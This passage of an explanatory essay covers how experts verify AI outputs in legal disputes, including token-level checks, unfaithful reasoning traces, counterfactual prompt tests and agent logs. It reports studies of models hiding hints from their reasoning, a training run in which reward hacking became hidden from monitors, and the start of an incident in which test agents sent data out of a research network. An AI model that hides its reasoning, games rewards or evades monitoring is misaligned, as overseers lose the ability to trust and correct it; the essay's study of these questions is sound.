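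Here *z* is a token's score, *g* is its random number, *T* is the temperature, *v* is the verifier's token and *r* is the recorded token. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. For the credit assistant's verdict, with a temperature of 1 and invented random numbers, the calculation might look like this.

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| moderate | 1.50 | 1.02 | 2.52 |
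| low | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The verifier's token is "moderate". If the record has "high", the gap is 0.02, and a rounding difference between two machines might explain it. If the record has "low", the gap is 2.82, which rounding would not plausibly produce. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few can't dominate, then averages the gaps over the whole text and compares the result with averages from runs known to be genuine. In those runs, over 98% of tokens match.

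Token-DiFR distinguished models compressed to 4 bits from uncompressed ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of a short memo. Its AUC was above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subtler faults need more text because most tokens still match. Detecting mild compression of the model's working memory, for example, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest of the three models tested, the basic score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the genuine runs came from several types of hardware.

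The method needs the model's weights or a trusted running copy, the exact input, and the provider's sampling procedure. It also needs the seed, unless the temperature was zero, because sampling then uses no random numbers. For a closed model, only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights can run the check. Providers are also phasing out seed and temperature settings, so records of recent chats with hosted models will rarely contain everything the method needs.

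A pass is also easy to misread, because a model can calculate scores for any text, including text a person wrote. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about a related method, in which the provider saves a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and submit calculations that match perfectly. They say a match proves "reconstructability", not "generation authenticity".

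The same weakness affects any check made without the seed. In the analyst's case, "high" and "moderate" were both likely outputs, so if someone at the firm had changed one to the other, a test of whether the model could plausibly have produced the text would not catch it.

Using the seed makes such an edit much harder to hide, but someone who controls the seed can try different ones until the model writes the verdict they want. "Low" had a probability of about 8%, so finding it would take 13 attempts on average. The text would be a real output of the named model and would pass Token-DiFR, but the record would leave out the other attempts. The test also doesn't show when the text was produced, since anyone with the weights could produce it years later. If a dispute is likely, the provider should choose the seed, or the firm should deposit it with an outside party before the run.

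### When the provider withdraws the model

All of these tests except a comparison with stored answers require a working copy of the model, and providers retire their models quickly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot has the date 29 September 2025 in its name. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 30 November, 14 months after that date. The undated alias stopped working at the same time. If the analyst had used it on 1 June 2026 and the lawyer had asked about the conclusion six months later, it would have been one day too late for a re-run. An audit firm that must keep its files for seven years would still be storing prompts for this model in 2033.

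Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and emails customers who are actively using it. A firm that used the model for one decision and then stopped may not get the email, and the supplier almost certainly won't. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each model, which is a year after release for its newest models. It plans to keep Claude Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027.

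OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after the full six months' notice. GPT-4o leaves OpenAI's API on 14 January 2027, but the company announced this only on 14 October, three months ahead, and doesn't explain the shorter notice on its page.

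The same model can be retired on different dates on different services. According to a reply to a question from Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum, GPT-4o's retirement date in ChatGPT did not apply to Azure, where Standard deployments, one of several kinds, had their own date. Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026 listed a later date for all three versions of GPT-4o, and an even later one for versions that customers had trained further.

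| Where GPT-4o runs | Retirement date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| Azure, Standard deployments | 31 March 2026 |
| Azure, general schedule as of June 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, customers' own fine-tuned versions | 1 October 2027 |

These dates matter in the Connecticut case, where Oreskes's team used GPT-4o through Azure. If Microsoft kept to its June schedule, it withdrew the model from Azure before Judge Oliver ruled in November. CLF has until 18 December to comply. If it produces any prompts that day, Shell will have 27 days to run them on OpenAI's own API, a different host from the one the team used. Shell may already be too late if the team used the May version, because OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns includes only the August and November 2024 versions.

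A prompt sent to a retired model doesn't always return an error. Microsoft says that some deployments in its government cloud switched automatically to GPT-4.1 when it retired the May 2024 version there on 31 March 2026. An expert who sends an old prompt to one of these deployments will get an answer from a different model, so they should check the model name returned with the answer. Microsoft can also retire a model with less notice than usual if it finds a security or compliance problem.

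### Getting access to a retired model

A firm that used an open-weight model and kept a copy of the weights is in the best position, because no provider can withdraw them. It should also keep the serving software and its settings, given how much the hosts of Kimi K2 differed.

For closed models, the weights may survive without being available to anyone outside the company. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore run Sonnet 4.5 again, but it doesn't promise to let anyone else use it. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. A litigant could ask Anthropic to run a few hundred prompts, or ask a court to order the company to do so, though a court might hesitate to impose this on a company that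 isn't a party to the case.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says that paying subscribers can still use the model in the chat product and that developers can request API access, which it intends to grant liberally. It makes no such commitment for other models. For Sonnet 4.5, a lawyer could also try Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages, both of which set their own retirement dates.

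OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, through its sales team. This might suit a bank with thousands of decisions to defend, but a supplier contesting one decision is unlikely to find it worth the money.

The cheapest remedy for most firms is to run the tests before the model is withdrawn. A hundred runs of a prompt like the analyst's cost about $13, so testing fifty important decisions would cost around $650. The firm should give an outsider a hash of the results so that it can't later keep only the convenient ones.

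The drawback is that the firm has to choose the tests before it knows what the challenger will ask. Repeating the original prompt a thousand times won't show a supplier how the model would have answered if the supplier were in a different country. Once a dispute has begun, the two sides should therefore check when the model will be shut down and agree on a set of tests before then.

### Using a successor instead

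If none of this is possible, the expert can send the prompt to a newer model, though which one to use is debatable. As a replacement for GPT-4o, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, while Microsoft's June schedule recommended GPT-5.1. A model from the same family is probably the closest substitute, since Gao and colleagues found that models within a family produce more similar text than models of similar size from different families. But their test could usually distinguish between models in the same family too.

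Suppose that Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5, rates the supplier's risk as low in all 20 runs. This is some evidence that the accounts don't support the verdict of "high", particularly if the newer model identifies a figure that Sonnet 4.5 misread. But the newer model may also have a different threshold for "high". The runs provide almost no evidence of how often Sonnet 4.5 would have answered "high", or which part of the prompt led it to that answer.

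If the firm kept other exchanges, it can check how often the successor gives the same verdict as the original. Suppose it sends 200 archived supplier questions to Sonnet 5.5 and gets the archived verdict for 180 of them. The successor then gives a different verdict for about one genuine record in ten, so a different verdict on this supplier is only weak evidence that the record isn't genuine.

Agreement has a similar limit. If Sonnet 5.5 also rates the risk as high, the firm can argue that the verdict was reasonable and not a quirk of one model. Thomas and colleagues rely on the same idea when they propose testing findings on the next model. But agreement doesn't show that the record is genuine, because anyone who invented the recorded answer would probably have chosen a verdict that the accounts could support.

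## Testing what moved the model's answer

To find out which part of the prompt led the model to its verdict, an expert can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. This has to be done while the original model is still available, because a successor can't show what influenced the original's answer. Testing takes work, so people may rely instead on the reasons the assistant gave. In the analyst's file, those reasons are low cash reserves and a late filing, but the supplier suspects that the real reason was its country.

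### The model's own explanation

A model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, one token at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are what produced the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. A user had asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. The show's popularity had not changed, so its position in the list affected the choice far more than its popularity did.

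The lawyer could ask the assistant afterwards whether it would have given the same verdict on a supplier from another country, but the reply would just be another output, written from the transcript of the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such replies are accurate. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and added a line giving the user's own opinion. The added line had changed the model's usual verdict in half of the 300 test cases for each model, and had made little or no difference in the other half. The researchers then asked each model whether its verdict would change without the line. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, so each was right about half the time, no better than chance.

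Open questions such as "why did you answer that?" didn't work much better. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers, its explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. An explanation that cites a factor is evidence that the factor mattered only if such explanations are less common when it didn't.

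Training the models to predict the effect of specific changes worked better. But a second model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did, so there was no sign that Qwen3-8B had special access to its own workings. The question is not settled, because an earlier study by Li and colleagues did find such access in a narrower test with the same pair of models.

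Some evidence also supports models' explanations. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that when models classified cases from tables of data, their explanations helped others predict how the models would classify altered data. Judging a supplier from its accounts is closer to that task than to judging a Reddit post. The cash reserves and the late filing are therefore sensible factors to test first, but the expert still has to test them.

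### Planting a hint

A reasoning trace can leave out something that changed the model's answer, even though it is written before the answer and so looks like better evidence than a later explanation. Researchers test for such omissions by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, they check whether the trace mentions the professor. A trace that argues for B only on other grounds has left out the hint that changed the answer.

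In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily more accurate about what changed the answer.

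Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those suggesting that the model had given a certain answer before. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found that on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%.

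Young's 41,832 runs amount to one run for each model, question and condition. Some answers will have changed by chance, even at a temperature of zero. In those cases the hint didn't cause the change, so a trace that leaves it out isn't misleading, and the true rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

The measured rates also depend on who or what judges whether a trace acknowledges the hint. When Young applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to an authority's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because "acknowledge" is vague. If a trace mentions that a professor favours B, then argues for B from first principles, readers can reasonably disagree about whether it admits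 the professor's influence. A claim that a model is "80% faithful" therefore means little without the classifier and the kind of hint.

An answer saved without its trace is even less informative. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where a word related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
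|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The keyword search is crude. It counted "source" as a sign that the model had noticed planted metadata, and a long trace may well contain that word for other reasons. Even so, the gap between trace and answer is too large to be explained by incidental uses of such words. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgment in the first study, yet in 92.5% of its cases here the hint appeared only in the trace. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. A user who sees only the answer or a summary of the trace may not learn that the model acknowledged the hint, because the provider may have withheld the text where it did so.

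### How training can silence a trace

A provider can accidentally make traces less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

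The share of the model's reward hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

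Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But a lawyer who obtains a trace usually can't find out whether the model's provider avoided the same mistake.

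### What a trace is still good for

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are not fully faithful. Young's counts support this, since about 88% of the traces contained a word related to the hint, against 33% of the answers. If the trace from the analyst's assistant discussed the supplier's country at length, the lawyer would have a strong reason to test whether the country affected the answer. A trace that never mentions the country is much less informative, because models often leave out what influenced them.

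Jia and colleagues distinguish three properties that a faithful trace should have. Writing *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, they define them as follows:

- *Sufficiency*: the trace determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
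- *Necessity*: changing the trace would change the answer.

A trace that justifies "high" entirely from the cash reserves could be sufficient, because anyone who read it would expect that verdict. It would still be incomplete if the country had also affected the verdict. Establishing necessity requires altering the trace, not just reading it, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 74% to 88% of deletions on five of six tasks. GPT-5.4 changed its answer after only 0.1% of deletions when judging whether film reviews were positive. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when deleting its sentences so rarely changes the answer.

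"Decorative" may be too strong a word for a step that can be deleted without changing the answer, because other steps may support the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.4 read a review that said "very, very slow" and wrote five steps, each enough on its own to produce the verdict "negative", so deleting one left four that made the same point. The same difficulty appears on a larger scale with Kimi-K2.5, which solved 2% of mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it. The reasoning clearly mattered, yet deleting a single sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

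### Measuring the effect of a change

Since neither explanations nor traces reliably identify causes, the expert needs a counterfactual test. Imagine that the analyst's prompt had included the line "We have doubts about this supplier, so explain why it is a high credit risk." This is milder than the "0% at fault" prompt in the 3M case, but it still points to an answer. The expert runs the original prompt 50 times, then runs a version with a neutral line in its place 50 times, with everything else in the context unchanged. The effect is the share of runs that give the recorded conclusion with the factor present, minus the share without it:

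effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

If "high" appears in 45 of 50 runs with the leading line and 20 of 50 without it, the effect is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if the expert repeated the whole test, is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/50 + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/50) = √(0.0018 + 0.0048) ≈ 0.081

An approximate 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.34 to 0.66 (1.96 standard errors either side), so the leading line clearly made "high" more likely. But the assistant also answered "high" in 40% of runs without that line, so the firm can fairly reply that the accounts alone often produced the same verdict.

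The approximation is unreliable when a share is close to 0 or 1. If all 50 runs had come out "high", the formula would show no uncertainty in that share, even though some would remain. An expert with results like that should use an exact or score-based method, available in standard statistical software.

A test that finds no clear effect is harder to interpret. Suppose the expert tests the supplier's suspicion by changing its country, and "high" appears in 45 of 50 runs with the real country and 44 of 50 with another. The effect is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to 14. The firm can't claim that the country made no difference, because the test could easily have missed an effect of ten points. It would take about 300 runs of each version to narrow the interval to five points either side of the estimate. At the earlier estimate of $13 per hundred runs, that would cost about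 $78, which is a small sum in most disputes.

### Choosing what to put in its place

The difficult part is deciding what the prompt should contain instead. Deleting the leading line also shortens the prompt and may leave the next sentence without its context, so a neutral sentence of similar length is usually better. No country is neutral, so the expert should try several when changing the country, and also decide whether to change the currency and address to match. Changing all three measures their combined effect, while changing only the country may cause the model to react to a mismatch that no real supplier would have.

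A replacement can also keep part of the factor it was meant to remove. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

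If they had chosen "upper" and "lower" instead, the error rate would have fallen only to about 57%, because these names also suggest the ends of a range. An expert who tried only that replacement would have badly underestimated how much the names mattered. The expert in the supplier's case should therefore write several neutral versions and report the result for each.

The same case illustrates how factors can interact. The table gives the error rate when the researchers replaced one name, both or neither.

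| | Second name is "min" | Second name is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| First name is "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First name is neutral | 17% | 3% |

Replacing "max" alone lowers the error rate by 70 points, and replacing "min" alone lowers it by 80. Replacing both lowers it by only 84 points, not the sum of 150. Neither name causes many errors without the other, so there is no good way to say how much of the error each one caused.

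In the opposite situation, each factor is enough by itself. The assistant might answer "high" if the prompt mentions thin cash reserves, a late filing or both. If both are in the prompt, removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, and an expert who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The expert could test combinations instead, but each added factor doubles the number of combinations. Five factors need 32 versions of the prompt, or 1,600 runs at 50 runs each, which would cost a little over $200.

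Testing many factors raises the risk of a false alarm, just as unsaved attempts do. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each needs a 99.75% interval, which extends about 3.02 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval for the leading line widens to 0.25 to 0.75, which still excludes zero, so the finding holds. An effect of 0.20 with the same standard error would be significant in a single test but not after this correction.

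Alternatively, the expert can search freely for factors that seem to affect the answer, then repeat the most promising test with fresh runs. Fresh runs matter because the largest of twenty measured effects is often partly luck and tends to shrink when measured again. In either case, the report should list every factor the expert tested.

### Testing explanations on a large scale

Karvonen and colleagues used counterfactual tests to study thousands of unexpected answers, mostly in real conversations between users and chatbots. For each prompt, they collected 30 responses from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, picked out behaviour that seemed odd and occurred in at least 30% of them, and then ran 10 to 15 experiments to find its cause. Before the experiments began, the system fixed one yes-or-no question that defined the behaviour. A separate model applied this question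 to every response, so the definition couldn't shift during the experiments to suit a favoured explanation.

The researchers then turned the results into claims that a given change to the prompt would alter how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and left out everything in between. They also removed changes that altered more than one thing and changes whose effect disappeared when the same idea was worded differently. Each check removed about a tenth of the claims.

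Because the thresholds are far apart, claims labelled true are unlikely to be due to chance, but those labelled false are less certain. With 30 runs on each side and a behaviour that occurs about half the time, a measured change of 15 points is compatible with a real change of up to 40 points. A "false" label therefore means only that the runs showed no large effect, and there may still be a real one.

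They used these claims to test whether *interpretability* tools, which examine a model's internal workings, help explain its behaviour. The three tools tested all read *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes activations in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks them down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true, first without any tool and then with each tool. The table gives the AUC of these estimates, where guessing scores 0.5.

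| Evidence available to Opus 4.8 | AUC for claims about Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without reasoning, and when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder: its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

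In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus about why Gemma had acted as it did. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared once in the prompt, as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing it stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the default value didn't matter. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

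The autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 claims where the change altered the behaviour, only three had descriptions that explicitly stated the causal link. An expert witness who offers such descriptions as proof of why a model gave its answer should have to confirm the explanation with a counterfactual test, which would then be better evidence than the descriptions.

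Interpretability can still be useful. The same kinds of tools have uncovered behaviour that researchers had trained into a model and hidden, probably because the hidden content stood out from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also barred methods that alter a model's activations, since these come close to running the counterfactual itself. And they chose behaviour whose causes could be found by changing the prompt. Interpretability matters most where no such change exists, for example when asking whether a model suspected it was being tested. The poor results are a warning about those cases, where the tools' output is harder to check. Outsiders can't use these tools on a closed model, because the tools need its activations.

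Reading only the transcript, Opus correctly identified about 73% of the changes that mattered and 74% of those that didn't. An experienced reader of chat logs might do about as well. That is accurate enough for choosing what to test, but too unreliable to replace the test.

### From a tendency to a single occasion

A counterfactual test measures what tends to affect a model's answers. The supplier wants to know what affected the answer on the day of the decision, which even a perfect measurement of that tendency can't fully show.

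Suppose the true rates of "high" are exactly 90% with the leading line and 40% without it. Out of 100 occasions, each with its own random draws, 90 would end in "high" with the line and 40 without it. The line must therefore have made the difference in at least 50 of the 90. It can't have made the difference in more than 60, because only 60 of the 100 occasions would have ended in something other than "high" without it. So if the recorded answer was "high", the probability that the line was responsible is between 56% (50/90) and 67% (60/90).

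More runs can't close the gap between those two figures, which would remain even if the expert knew both rates exactly. With only 50 runs of each version, the lower figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 69%. This matters because civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The expert could be sure that the line had a large effect in general and still be unable to say that it probably decided this case.

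Fixing the random draws can narrow the gap. If the firm used an open-weight model and recorded the seed, the expert can repeat the original run, then change the prompt while keeping the same random numbers. Suppose the software samples as in the Token-DiFR example, adding a random number to each word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. Suppose also that the scores for "high", "moderate" and "low" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0 with the leading line, and 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 without it. Here are two possible sets of draws.

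| Random numbers (high, moderate, low) | Totals with the line | Totals without the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, −0.30 | 2.50, 1.80, −0.30: "high" | 1.50, 1.80, 0.20: "moderate" |
| 1.40, 0.30, −0.30 | 3.40, 1.80, −0.30: "high" | 2.40, 1.80, 0.20: "high" |

The line affects the scores equally in both rows, but it determined the verdict only in the first. If the record contains the seed, the expert can find out which row describes the actual run. Ordinary repeated sampling can't distinguish the rows because it uses new random numbers every time.

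This works best when the verdict comes at the start of the output. If the model reasons for 500 tokens first, a change to the prompt will probably alter an early word, and the same random numbers will then apply to different sentences. The comparison is still repeatable, but the random numbers no longer meaningfully link the two runs. An investigator who replays an AI agent's actions faces this problem at every step.

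The result also depends on the sampling program. Some programs draw a single random number for each token and use it to pick from the list of probabilities. Removing the line can change a particular answer under one program but not under another, even if both give "high" the same probability with the line and the same probability without it. The expert therefore has to use the original program, along with the same weights, context, hardware and settings.

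At a temperature of zero there are no random draws to fix, so if the system repeats exactly, one run of each version shows whether the change alters the answer. But if "high" and "moderate" were nearly tied, almost any change, even an extra space, might have altered it. The expert should make a dozen trivial changes for comparison. If half of them also turn "high" into "moderate", removing the leading line had no more effect than a trivial change can have.

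With a hosted model, the expert usually can't fix the draws. The expert can then give only a range of probabilities about the recorded answer, such as 56% to 67%, and only if the re-runs used the original snapshot and context.

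## Reading the record of an AI agent

So far the analyst's assistant has given one answer to one prompt. Firms also hand such work to an *agent*, a model that software calls repeatedly so that it can use tools and read the results before it answers. Each step can add files, web pages, program output, messages from other agents and the model's own notes to the context. Most of what the model reads arrives during the run, so the prompt and final output can be complete and genuine and still leave out nearly everything the conclusion was based on. To see that material, a reader needs the *trajectory*, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and actions.

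### How a wrong figure reaches the conclusion

Suppose the analyst gives an agent a folder with the supplier's accounts and the firm's credit criteria, and asks it to rate the credit risk. The supplier has $12 million in cash and owes $10 million within a year.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the files in the folder |
| 2 | It opens the accounts, which are a scanned PDF |
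| 3 | The text-recognition tool returns the cash balance as "$1.2 million" |
| 4 | The same tool correctly returns short-term debts of $10 million |
| 5 | A calculator divides 1.2 by 10 and returns 0.12 |
| 6 | The agent saves "cash ratio 0.12" in a notes file |
| 7 | A web search returns the supplier's filing history |
| 8 | The agent notes that the last filing was late |
| 9 | The context is nearly full, so the software replaces it with a summary: "Cash ratio 0.12, late filing" |
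| 10 | The agent reads the firm's criteria, which treat a ratio below 0.5 as high risk |
| 11 | A second agent, which receives only the summary and the criteria, confirms that 0.12 is below 0.5 |
| 12 | The agent answers "High risk, because of thin cash reserves and a late filing" |

The correct ratio is 1.2, more than twice the threshold. Everything after step 3 is reasonable given the information the agent had.

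The basic record holds the analyst's request and step 12. The supplier's lawyer could compare the answer with the accounts and see that the reserves aren't thin. But the lawyer couldn't tell whether the tool misread the page, the model miscopied the number or the model made it up. The stored result of step 3 and the PDF would together show which happened. The log alone isn't enough, because it accurately records the wrong result that the tool returned.

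The lawyer could also see from the log that the second agent never saw the accounts and, at step 11, could check only that one number was smaller than another. This would keep the lawyer from mistaking that step for a second opinion.

### What a usable log contains

Inspect is free software for testing AI models, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. Its log format is well suited to reviewing what an agent did. The log lists the task, the model and the settings, followed by a transcript of each attempt. The transcript records every model call with the messages the model received, and every tool call with its arguments and result. It also records errors, scores and changes to stored data. The user may have to turn on an option to keep the exact request sent to the model provider.

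OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI. They divide a run into *spans*, such as one model call or one tool call, each with a start, an end and usually a parent. The parent links make it easy to see which agent called which tool. But as of 2025, recording the text of messages and tool results was optional, and the conventions recommended leaving it off by default. Such a log would show that a text-recognition tool ran at step 3 and how long it took, but not that it returned the figure $1.2 million.

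| What the log should hold | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every model call, with the full context | What the model had read when it chose each step |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and complete result | Whether an error came from the tool or the model |
| Copies of files and web pages as the agent read them | Whether an error came from the source or the tool |
| Each summary of the context, with the text it replaced | What the agent lost or distorted along the way |
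| Messages between agents, and what each agent had seen | Whether a check was independent |
| Changes to files and outside systems | What the agent did, whatever its final answer claims |
| Human approvals and interruptions | Who could have stopped it |
| Versions of the model, tools and agent software | Whether a later run is comparable |

The last row is easy to neglect, because a tool can change while its name stays the same. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned files, so that a later reader can find out who changed each file and when.

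### Replaying a run and starting again

An expert can use such a log to *replay* the run by giving the model the recorded tool results rather than calling the tools again. The expert can instead do a fresh run, in which the agent starts from the original prompt and uses live tools.

A replay tests whether the model would take the same steps given the same information. It works only while the agent makes the same tool calls as before. If the agent opens another file or searches for different words, the log contains no result for that call. The expert then has to stop, call the real tool, or have another model invent a plausible result. The expert should also note the point at which the log no longer had a matching result.

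A fresh run tests whether the procedure still leads to the same conclusion. The supplier may have filed new accounts since the original run, so a different rating wouldn't show that the log was false. A fresh run can also do damage, for example by emailing the supplier's bank a second time.

Either way, small differences add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each has a 98% chance of repeating, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run repeats is

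0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 36%. For 200 steps it is under 2%. To make a 50-step run repeat 90% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.8% of the time.

Real steps aren't independent, because once the agent does one thing differently, it reads different text, which makes further differences more likely. But many differences don't change the conclusion. An agent that reads the criteria before the accounts can still give the same rating, so the chance of reaching the same conclusion may be well above 36%.

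The expert can keep differences from building up by restarting the model from recorded points. For example, the expert gives the model the recorded history up to step 9, compares what it does next with the recorded step 10, and repeats this for the other steps. An early difference then can't affect later comparisons, much as in the token-by-token check of a single answer. This method can't show how likely the agent was to reach step 9.

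### Finding the step that caused the failure

A careful reader can find the misread figure in a 12-step log in a few minutes. Logs of real runs can have hundreds of steps, so researchers have tested whether models can read them instead.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the *decisive error* in each log, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and models then tried to find it. At best, the models named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had people mark 841 errors in 148 agent logs. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the type and the location of an error.

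The models in both studies are old, and current ones probably do better. But the question is hard partly because it is about what would have happened if one step had been different, and people who label logs by reading them are also guessing at that. *AgenTracer* (2025) avoids some of the guesswork by replaying failed runs with a step corrected, or by planting an error in successful runs.

Which error counts as decisive also depends on the definition. In the supplier's case, the decisive error is at step 3, but the outcome would also have changed if the second agent had opened the accounts at step 11. If the dispute is about whether the firm took reasonable care, its decision to give the checking agent only a summary may matter more than a misread digit.

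As with chat logs, a model's reading of the record is best used to pick candidates for a counterfactual test. The expert could replace $1.2 million with $12 million in the stored result of step 3, replay the run 50 times from there, and compare the ratings with those from 50 replays of the original. The expert has to correct the error where it entered, because if only the summary at step 9 were corrected, the notes file would still contain 0.12 and the agent might read it again. If most of the corrected runs still gave a "high" rating because of the late filing, the misreading would be an error that didn't decide the rating.

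### The July 2026 incident

AISI and Anthropic have run tests of this kind on a much more serious failure. AISI was testing how well agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. So the first warning came from network traffic, not the agents' logs.

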